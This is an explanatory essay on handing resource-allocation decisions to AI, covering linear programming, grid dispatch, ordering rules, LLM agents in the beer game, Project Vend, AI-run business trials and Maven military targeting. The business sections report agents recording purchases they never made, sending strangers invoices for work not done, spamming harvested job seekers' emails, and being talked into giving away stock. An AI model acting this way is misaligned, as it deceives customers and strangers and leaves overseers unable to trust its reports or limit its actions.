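# Delegating production, military and financial resource allocation to AI: how it works and what can go wrong

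## What it means to delegate an allocation decision

An allocation divides a limited resource, such as steel, aircraft sorties or capital, among competing uses. The allocator is whoever or whatever chooses the division, such as a plant manager, a planning ministry, an investment committee or a computer program. Delegating an allocation decision to a machine means giving it the power to choose the division, whether or not a person checks the choice afterwards. Companies, armed forces and financial firms have relied on computers for parts of this work for decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy and the state. It lists trading, logistics and product recommendation as areas where algorithms already make some of the choices, though it judges that people still guide most economic activity. Recent AI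 systems can do much more of the job at once, from reading the order book to placing the orders.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans built his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), around the phrase "best use of scarce resources". He warned that each noun and adjective in the phrase needs a definition, and that the definitions must change with the circumstances. Someone must decide what counts as best, and for whom, before any calculation starts.

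### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a factory makes trucks and artillery shells from the same steel. At the start of each month, it records how much steel it has (100 tonnes) and how much it needs for each truck (2 tonnes) and each batch of shells (1 tonne). Scales and stock software can collect nearly all of this data. A statistical model can then forecast how many trucks buyers will take and what each product will be worth. Next, a person or software chooses how many trucks and batches of shells to make. A manager approves the plan, or a rule in the software lets it through. The factory then issues purchase orders and shift rosters, which software can also do. At the end of the month, the planners compare results with expectations. If the presses wasted more steel than expected, the planners raise the figure for steel per truck before the process repeats.

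A machine may take any of these steps without taking the others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it, and leaves the designer to decide how far to automate each part. The paper also observes that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Learning, the last step, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a system that retrains itself on each month's results will choose differently the next month, even if nobody has approved the change.

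The distinction between forecasting and choosing matters most for what follows. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), the paper that founded modern portfolio theory, opens by separating two stages. The first goes from observation to beliefs about how securities will perform, and the second from those beliefs to a choice of portfolio. Markowitz's mathematics dealt only with the second stage, and even a perfect method of choosing can't correct bad beliefs. To form the beliefs, he recommended statistics corrected by the judgment of practical men.

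### How much the machine may decide

With decision support, the system proposes an allocation, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. Under approval by exception, the plan takes effect automatically unless it crosses a limit that people set beforehand, such as a maximum order value, in which case a person must approve it. Under full delegation, the plan takes effect without approval, and people learn of it from its results or from a log.

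Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide the scale more finely, according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or proposes a consequential action, which is close to approval by exception. The observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. They describe one agent, with the same model and tools, at all five levels to argue that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability. A firm can limit a highly capable planner to making proposals, and it can also let a crude rule ("reorder when stock falls below 50") manage a warehouse's stock without approval, which would be the right choice for many firms.

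Which decisions an agent may make is a separate question from how independently it makes them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, calls the first "authority" and the second "autonomy." An agent at the steel works might decide shell production on its own but have no say over trucks, or it might draft the whole plan but need approval for every line.

Moving up the scale also changes the work people do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five permitted levels. At one of them, people supervise an agent and can still interrupt it and reverse what it did. At the next level up, the agent acts within policies fixed in advance, nobody supervises individual steps, and there is no routine way to undo them. Managers who used to judge plans now write rules for plans that do not exist yet, which is harder and less familiar work.

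A required signature is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. According to the same scheme, advice alone can degrade human decisions, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. A manager who signs every plan without reading it keeps formal authority (the recognised right to decide), but real authority (effective control of the outcome) has passed to the software.

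Delegating a decision properly involves more than granting the power to make it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. Practice is often less clear. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that development teams bury decisions about what an agent may do, and how people take back control, in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings. Whether an agent may buy 500 tonnes of steel without asking could then depend on a line of configuration that no manager has read.

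### The arithmetic of a plan

Suppose that a truck is worth 5 (in thousands of dollars, or any other unit), that a batch of shells is worth 2, and that buyers want at most 30 trucks. Write x for the number of trucks and y for the number of batches. The planner's problem is to

maximise 5x + 2y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 and x ≤ 30, with neither x nor y below zero.

The quantity to maximise is called the objective function. The inequalities are constraints, or limits on the plan, and a plan that satisfies all of them is called feasible. This is a linear programme because every expression is a sum of multiples of x and y.

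Trucks earn 2.5 per tonne of steel and shells earn 2, so the steel goes to trucks first. Thirty trucks use 60 tonnes and earn 150. The remaining 40 tonnes make 40 batches of shells, which earn 80, for a total of 230.

The manager can confirm that no better mixture exists without trying the alternatives. The value of any plan, 5x + 2y, equals 2 × (2x + y) + x. The steel used is 2x + y, which cannot exceed 100, and x cannot exceed 30, so no feasible plan is worth more than 200 + 30 = 230. The same method works for problems with thousands of variables, though a computer then has to find the multipliers (here 2 for steel and 1 for x).

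The multipliers, 2 for steel and 1 for the limit on trucks, are shadow prices. A shadow price is the amount by which the best attainable value rises when one constraint loosens by one unit. With one more tonne of steel, the works makes one more batch, worth 2. With a buyer for one more truck, it gains 5 but gives up two batches, worth 4, to free the steel, so the net gain is 1. These are not market prices, and they hold only near the present plan. If the yard held less than 60 tonnes, an extra tonne would go into trucks and be worth 2.5. Koopmans lists the general rules. Anything the plan leaves partly unused has a shadow price of zero, since more of it would change nothing, and every activity in use breaks even at shadow prices. For example, a truck's value of 5 equals two tonnes of steel at 2 each plus 1 for its place under the limit.

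Shadow prices also make it possible to split a decision among several people or programs. Suppose a workshop invents a trailer that uses 3 tonnes of steel and is worth 7. The foreman can decide whether to make it without seeing the whole plan. At the shadow price of 2 a tonne, the steel costs 6, so the trailer is worth making, at least in small numbers. Kantorovich (1975), in *Mathematics in Economics*, hoped for a similar system for the Soviet economy, with indices that would let each local body profit from decisions that were good for the whole economy.

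### Where the method came from

Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, came to economics by accident. In his note for the Nobel Foundation, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, he recalls that the laboratory of the Plywood Trust consulted him in 1938 on how to distribute raw materials among machines to get the most out of the equipment. The best plan in such a problem always lies at a corner of the feasible region. The steel example has only four corners, worth 0, 150, 200 and 230, so anyone can compare them, but the plywood problem had far too many. Kantorovich found a method that avoided checking every corner, then noticed that the same mathematics applied to cutting material, sowing fields and routing transport. His 1939 booklet set all this out, including shadow prices. Western scholars did not learn of it until about twenty years later.

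Meanwhile, the US Air Force had arrived at the same approach. George Dantzig, mathematical adviser to its comptroller in 1946, had to speed up the calculation of deployment, training and supply programmes. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, says that the first version of the model had no objective function. Planners had too many possible plans to compare (there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 70 men to 70 jobs), so those in charge issued ground rules instead. In 1947 Dantzig replaced the rules with an explicit objective and devised the simplex method, which moves from corner to neighbouring corner of the feasible region in search of a better value of the objective. Two of the first problems solved with it, by hand, were the Berlin Airlift and the cheapest adequate diet, according to an interview in INFORMS's *George Dantzig*.

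Dantzig thought the explicit objective mattered as much as the algorithm. He wrote that a commander asked for the goal will say it is to win the war, but when pressed, a Navy man will say he wants battleships and an Air Force general will say he wants bombers. Writing the objective down exposes this confusion of means with ends to argument, but it does not supply the right objective. Looking back in 1975, Kantorovich complained that the data were often full of errors or missing, and that what consumers wanted was much harder to put into a formula than what factories could make.

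The same people influenced finance. Markowitz took Koopmans's course at Chicago, and in *Harry M. Markowitz* he credits techniques he learned from Dantzig at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for his later work on computing portfolios quickly. An investor allocates capital instead of steel, and weighs expected return against risk.

### Three kinds of system

Very different machines now sit at different points of the loop, and people can check their work to very different degrees.

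| System | Takes in | Returns | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical optimiser | An objective function, constraints and figures that someone else supplies | A plan, often with shadow prices | Whether the plan obeys every constraint and, often, a proof that no better one exists; not whether the model fits the world |
| Learned forecasting model | Past records, such as orders, prices or sensor readings | An estimate, such as next month's demand | Its record against past outcomes; a single forecast only once the outcome is in |
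| Language model agent | Instructions, files, conversation, output from other software | A formulation, a forecast, a program, a plan or a completed action | Whatever its output allows, from a testable plan to an order that has already gone out |

Optimisers give the strongest guarantee. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, reports an optimal plan, it has proved that no feasible plan does better. If no feasible plan exists, Gurobi can identify a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The guarantee applies only within the model, so it does not cover the accuracy of forecasts used as inputs, such as an estimate that buyers want at most 30 trucks.

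A language model agent, which plans and acts through software tools, is harder to classify because it can be used at almost any stage of an allocation decision. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, sorts the research by whether the model formulates the problem, supplies its inputs, designs the solution method, or makes the decision directly. How well the models perform, and how easily people can judge their performance, varies a good deal across these four uses.

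Tso and colleagues tested direct decisions by giving six models 200 fully specified problems and no solver. A program checked each answer against every constraint and recomputed the objective, ignoring the value the model reported. The best model produced a feasible plan 65% of the time. Average success ranged from 85% on choosing sites for facilities to 0.8% on assigning crews. The models date from early 2026 or before and worked without tools, so these results are weak evidence of how a current agent with a solver would perform.

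Baek's results, from August, are much stronger. Baek gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, an exact mathematical statement of each problem and a place to run code. In all ten classes of problem tested, which covered inventory, queues and product assortment, the model on average came within 0.1% of the best method in the source papers or beat it. It could also write one algorithm for a whole class, in code that people can read, whereas earlier learned policies were black boxes. There is no proof of how far the code might fall short on new cases, and the resulting policy did substantially worse when Baek defined a class too broadly.

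Real clients do not describe their problems in exact mathematical terms. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 31 tasks from paid industrial projects, gave agents the original files with identifying details removed, and let them question a simulated client who knew the business but no optimisation. It then tested the agents' plans with hidden programs. Across eleven models, between 45% and 88% of deliveries were feasible. The feasible ones averaged 97% to 101% of the quality that human experts had achieved, so poor optimisation was seldom the problem. Formulation mistakes, such as omitted constraints and misread objectives, were prominent. The agents also asked at least 87% of their questions before writing any solver code and rarely asked more afterwards.

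The researchers could catch those failures because experts had written the checkers beforehand. A company that gives an agent the whole job, including formulating the problem, has no checker unless it pays someone to build one. Without one, the company could adopt a plan that is provably optimal for a misstated version of its problem.

### Four routes to large-scale harm

Delegating these decisions need not be disastrous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation could still cause large-scale harm in four ways. A system may pursue the wrong objective, or the right one with wrong estimates, and send steel, weapons or money to the wrong place. Many allocators may fail at the same moment because they share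 models, data or suppliers. Power may become concentrated among the few people who own or command the systems everyone else depends on. And people may lose control of the decisions altogether, without any sudden takeover, if those who insist on keeping control lose out to competitors, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

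## How AI systems allocate production

### Electricity dispatch

Grid operators delegated the allocation of electricity generation to computers decades before language models existed. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and most grids can store only a little of what they produce, so each power station's output must be adjusted continually. Regional grid operators cover about two-thirds of American electricity demand, and their software decides how much each plant should generate and sends it instructions roughly every five minutes, a process called dispatch. Machine learning helps to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, but a classical optimiser like the one for steel calculates the dispatch. It minimises the cost of generation while meeting demand and keeping every plant and power line within its limits.

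Suppose three plants can each produce 100 megawatts (MW), at costs of $20, $30 and $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh). When demand is 150 MW, the cheapest plan runs the first plant at full output and the second at half. One more megawatt would come from the second plant, so the shadow price of demand is $30 per MWh, and in most such markets every plant that runs receives that price. When demand reaches 210 MW, the third plant has to supply the last 10 MW, and the price of all 210 MW rises to $80 per MWh. The cost of generation rises from $3,500 to $5,800 an hour, while the amount buyers pay rises from $4,500 to $16,800 an hour.

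The plants' owners usually submit the cost figures themselves, as offers, which gives them a reason to cheat. Suppose one company owns the first two plants and, with demand at 150 MW, pretends that the second has broken down. The third plant replaces it, the price rises to $80, and the company's profit goes from $1,000 an hour to $6,000. Grid operators therefore pay market monitors to look for this kind of manipulation.

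The limited capacity of power lines complicates the plan. Suppose the two cheaper plants are in the countryside, the third is in a city that uses all 150 MW, and the line between them can carry only 120 MW. The countryside then supplies 120 MW, and the expensive city plant must make the other 30 MW. Supplying one more megawatt for an hour costs $30 in the countryside and $80 in the city, so electricity has a different price in each place. One more megawatt of line capacity would save the $50 difference every hour. Real grids have thousands of locations that can each have a different price. The optimiser must also leave enough spare capacity for the grid to keep working if any one large plant or line suddenly fails.

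Control room staff can override the result. They can order a plant to run that the optimiser left idle, hold another back, lower the limit on a line they distrust and, as a last resort, cut off customers. Regulators can also intervene. During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, the software's prices fell to around $1,200 per MWh while the grid operator was cutting off homes, and the state's utility commission ordered prices up to the legal cap of $9,000. Most of the time, nobody reviews individual instructions. This is reasonable when the problem has a narrow objective, good measurements and a new solution every five minutes, but a company that buys parts may not discover a mistake for weeks.

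### Automated purchasing

Ordering software needs a demand forecast, a rule for how much to order, and a way to choose the supplier. Consider a chain of garages that fits about 100 tyres a week, orders once a week and waits two weeks for delivery. Today's order has to last until next week's order arrives, three weeks from now, so the chain needs 300 tyres to cover expected demand. It also needs some spare. If weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20 tyres, and the weeks are independent, the standard deviation over three weeks is 20 × √3, or about 35. With 57 spare tyres (1.645 × 35, for a normal distribution), the risk of running out is about 5%. The rule is then

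order = 357 − (tyres in stock + tyres already on order).

With 130 in stock and 150 on the way, the software orders 77.

The choice of supplier affects the same calculation. A supplier who charges less but takes six weeks to deliver forces the chain to cover seven weeks, which raises the spare stock from 57 tyres to 87 and delays the chain's response to any change in demand. Software can weigh these drawbacks against the lower price, but it can't allow for a supplier's unstable finances unless somebody provides that information.

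Software that ignored the tyres already on order would order 227 tyres instead of 77, and would do much the same the following week because the first batch would still be in transit.

Even a rule that counts everything correctly can amplify changes in demand. Suppose the chain keeps no spare stock and uses last week's sales as its forecast. When weekly sales rise from 100 tyres to 110 and stay there, the chain orders 110 to replace what it sold, plus 30 to raise its three-week target from 300 to 330. Its wholesaler therefore sees orders jump from 100 to 140 and then settle at 110. If the wholesaler follows the same rule, it orders 260 tyres one week and 20 the next. A distributor supplying the wholesaler would then order 740, more than seven times the usual 100, followed by none at all, although sales rose by only 10%. Without the delivery delay, the chain would need to cover only one week,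 and its first order would be 120.

In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow larger at each step up the supply chain from retailer to manufacturer. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), earlier research traced the effect to forecasting, ordering in batches, rationing and price changes. When experimenters removed all four causes, the swings persisted, partly because players failed to count goods already on order, a mistake language model agents also make.

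### Language models in the beer game

Those experiments used the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much beer to order from the next one up the chain. Shipments take about two weeks. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players aren't allowed to talk to each other. They pay for unsold stock and late deliveries, and together try to keep the whole chain's costs down.

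In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each role to a language model agent and ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model. Customers bought four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The researchers compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

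| Agents | Average cost | Cost of worst run | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any special help, GPT-5 mini ran up 33% lower costs than the student teams, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, ran up 77% lower costs. Older models' costs were about twice the students'. Students are a fair stand-in for managers, since earlier studies found that the two groups play the beer game about equally well. But both play badly. In John Sterman's 1989 experiment, teams' costs were about ten times those of a well-tuned simple ordering rule. Beating people at the game is therefore weak evidence that an agent should replace a company's existing ordering software.

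With the same agents and the same customers, a single run could cost more than twice the agents' own average. Buyers who adopt such systems because others have done so worry about this variation less than they should.

A firm that picks an agent because its rivals have one has probably seen only its average results. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units, orders still varied from run to run, and the variation grew closer to the factory and in later weeks. Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, which suggests the problem was more a poor ordering policy than random noise. The models overreacted to late deliveries and neglected beer already on its way.

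Telling every agent what customers were buying that week lowered costs for all the models that received this information. Data on stock and deliveries brought the agents little benefit and often made the swings worse. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) notes that human players did better when they could see one another's stock, though they still produced a bullwhip.

Two other remedies worked better. The first was a budget cap on each agent, enforced by software outside the model, which cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The second was further training that rewarded low costs and pooled experience from all four positions in the chain. The last row of the table shows its results. When the researchers instead trained each agent separately on its own costs, extreme orders persisted. Real supply chains are more like this case, because a retailer and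 its suppliers are different firms and seldom share their accounts. The models in these tests are also well behind the best of December 2026, so the cost figures will become outdated sooner than the reasons for running any new agent 30 times before trusting it with a budget.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran into problems in 2021 after tying automated forecasts to house purchases it could not quickly reverse. Its Zillow Offers business, launched in 2018, made homeowners fast cash offers, then repaired and resold the houses it bought. It set each offer by forecasting the resale price some months ahead and subtracting repair costs, fees and a margin.

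Early in 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's forecasts. The company made more than it expected on each house, but it also lost sellers to rivals who bid higher, so it raised its offers. Then price growth slowed. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. In October it stopped signing new purchases, saying it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell the houses. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff, and it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million.

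Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed forecasting, saying that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had anticipated. That explanation has some merit, but the business also had a built-in problem that better average accuracy wouldn't fix. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the model values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. The model is right on average, but the second owner is much more likely to accept, so the company tends to buy the houses it has overvalued.

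Managers still decided how much to spend on the basis of the forecasts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month, from interviews with former employees, that executives anxious to catch up with their rival Opendoor had raised offers and made it harder for pricing staff to object. They also let the company buy houses three times as fast as it sold them. Opendoor, which also used automated pricing, bought more than 15,000 houses in the same quarter and took no comparable loss at the time. It wrote down $573 million a year later, after mortgage rates had risen, so its method was risky too. The forecasts were wrong, but the managers deserve the larger share of the blame because it was their job to cap the number of unsold houses, which would have made the same errors much less expensive.

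### Project Vend

Zillow's software only priced houses. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, gave a language model agent nearly every job in a small shop. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and played the part of wholesaler.

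Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only noted the request. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

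Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Some of the most useful changes were mundane. The stock system now showed what each item had cost, customers could pay before the agent ordered, and the agent's instructions told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because the researchers changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, nobody can say how much each contributed.

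A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Neither objected to a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

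The improved shop still depended on people. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase, and people had to step in when its dealings with customers became awkward. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing it for bargains. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* took over the testing, they persuaded a machine to give away its whole stock.

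### AI-run companies

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that he didn't think humans could run the vending business much better than AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him predicting that AI could run something like Walmart in two years. Petersson sells this technology, and his own larger ventures have had much worse results.

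In April, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 to open a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. About a month later, the café had sold $5,700 in food and drink and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Opening a café is expensive, so an early loss proves little, but the café was still doing badly in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and many days when running the AI cost as much as the café took in. Andon's shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September.

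Andon Labs then ran a more controlled test. On 30 November it gave three leading models five new businesses each, and every business had $1,000, a bank account and a website. The models ran the businesses for 77 hours without human help. *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all fifteen lost money, from $18 for a business called Exhibit Volume to $503 for one that printed funeral programmes.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
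|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away willing customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Claude spent heavily on advertising and turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for typical human-run businesses. The losses exclude computing costs. Three days is very little time to make a new business profitable, and no human founders worked under the same rules, so the test is better evidence of how the models differ than of whether they could ever turn a profit.

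With fewer rules, some agents behaved far worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam.

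The most ambitious project has so far only been announced. Skyfall, a start-up whose founders previously sold an AI company to Microsoft, said in July that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. The aim is to double revenue within six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). With an established business, the AI would not have to find a first customer, which most of Andon's fifteen failed to do. The result would also be harder to interpret, since a good product or a larger advertising budget can increase revenue, and doubling revenue need not produce any profit.

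### What agents can sustain

Current agents handle bounded tasks well, even ones with many steps, such as finding a supplier, building a website or applying for a permit. They can also keep a simple business going when its choices change little from week to week. The office vending machines are the best real example. In simulation, GPT-6 Sol turned $500 into an average of $14,428 over a year of running a vending machine, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

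AI agents are much less dependable at remembering their own commitments. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and repeatedly ordered too much or too little bread. Andon Labs attributes this to old orders dropping out of the limited stretch of text the model can work with at once. An agent that bought supplies for a *Fortune* conference lost track of several requests, recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before. At the San Francisco shop, the AI manager recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

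AI agents also handle long stretches without instructions poorly. Almost every agent in Bottleneck Labs' test chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

An old method at least solves the problem of forgetting past orders. A database records how many tyres are already on the way to the garage chain, and the ordering rule always subtracts that number. A café could let an agent deal with the bakers and use a similar rule to set the quantity of bread, with a hard limit on each order.

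## How AI systems allocate military resources

Armed forces have much the same supply problems as the garage chain, but an enemy is also trying to destroy their stock and the trucks that carry it. They must divide ammunition, aircraft, crews and fuel among more tasks than they can carry out at once. Most public evidence on how AI helps with this is American, and it starts with the choice of targets.

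### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

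*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user plans a strike with Maven. Computer vision software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a video feed. When the user selects the target, another algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could attack it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders one to attack and watches the result. Each strike includes a small allocation decision, because an aircraft on its way to one target can't attack another. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, adds that Maven's tools can also draft, test and rank whole courses of action. A person must approve the strike, so all of this is decision support.

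Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Supporters often say that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In a series of exercises, about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which relied on more than 2,000 staff. Their job was to find, check and prioritise targets and assign them to units that could fire.

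The true ratio may well be much smaller than 100 to 1, because the corps was practising while the 2003 cell was fighting a war, but the gain would still be large. The two counts may also cover different staff, since the 20 people worked in the cell itself and the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported it. Neither count includes the pilots, mechanics and truck drivers who carry out the strikes.

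Much of the saving probably comes from collecting data faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, software that did all the gathering would let one analyst do the work of 33 without thinking any faster.

Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people share the work, each has 72 seconds per decision, and people in a hurry tend to accept whatever the AI system recommends.

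### Ammunition resupply

Faster targeting uses up ammunition faster. During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes similar software for supplying artillery units with ammunition and scheduling air strikes, two jobs that must keep up with faster targeting. According to the report, neither system exists, though parts of them may be in development, so the expected savings are estimates.

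Resupply starts with planners forecasting how much ammunition each unit will need, based on the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation. Maven already stores the targets, including those that staff are still working on, so it could update the forecast whenever the plan of attack changes.

Next, each unit sends headquarters a stock report of what it has, what it has fired and what it expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army software team is developing a faster digital version, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose feeding it directly into Maven.

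Staff then write an order. Today they have to check the units' figures by hand and find out what the depots hold. Suppose an artillery battery expects to fire 600 shells over the next three days, reports 300 in stock and has 200 on the way. It needs 100 more. If the stock report is a day old and the battery has fired 150 shells since, the correct order is 250. With live figures, Maven could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send.

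The last step is distribution, which means deciding which trucks and drivers will carry the ammunition and by which roads. Parcel companies such as UPS solve a similar problem every day, but they don't deliver off-road or under fire. Suppose a convoy with 200 shells can take a short road in two hours, with a 20% risk of losing everything, or a long road in five hours, with a 2% risk. On average, 160 shells arrive by the short road and 196 by the long one. An optimiser that maximises the average number of shells delivered will pick the long road, even if the battery that needs them is under attack and will run out in three hours. Someone has to specify how much harm a late delivery does and how to weigh that against the lives of the drivers.

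Army engineers are working on maps that show the condition of routes and the threats along them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce a delivery plan in minutes if the maps are good enough. Staff could use the time saved to respond sooner or examine more alternatives.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Aircraft are harder to schedule than trucks. A strike needs a weapon that suits the target, an aircraft that can carry it and a qualified crew. It may also need escorts, jamming of enemy radar, and a tanker to refuel the aircraft in flight. American forces plan these flights through the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of a day's flying. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War.

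| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What planners produce | Proposed role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Directions for the day's operations | None |
| Choosing targets | 60 to 36 | A ranked list of targets | Keep one current list for every headquarters |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | A master plan that matches targets with weapons, aircraft and times | Gather the data for choosing weapons; draft the allocation |
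| Writing orders | 18 to 12 | Call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and other details | Draft the orders for people to approve |

Much of this work is still done in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters can have different versions. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another is still using yesterday's file, aircraft may bomb it anyway. A single shared list would be useful even without AI.

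As part of the third stage, planners allocate the available aircraft, crews, weapons and tankers to missions and decide the order. Late changes are the hardest part. Suppose a commander adds an urgent target. The strike takes two aircraft from another mission, their replacements have to come from a more distant base, and those replacements need a tanker that a third mission was going to use. In a plan with hundreds of targets, people seldom have time to trace all the consequences, so the target list closes 36 hours before flying. A few aircraft stay on alert for surprises, but not enough to handle dozens of changes. The report includes a firsthand account of how this delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

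Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that software could draft an allocation in minutes. With human review and revision, the work might take a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 now. The current figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, but an official manual from 2024 describes much the same timetable. If allocation took three hours and nothing else changed, the whole cycle would still last 57 to 63 hours. A much shorter cycle would also require faster target selection and order writing, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect large time savings in both.

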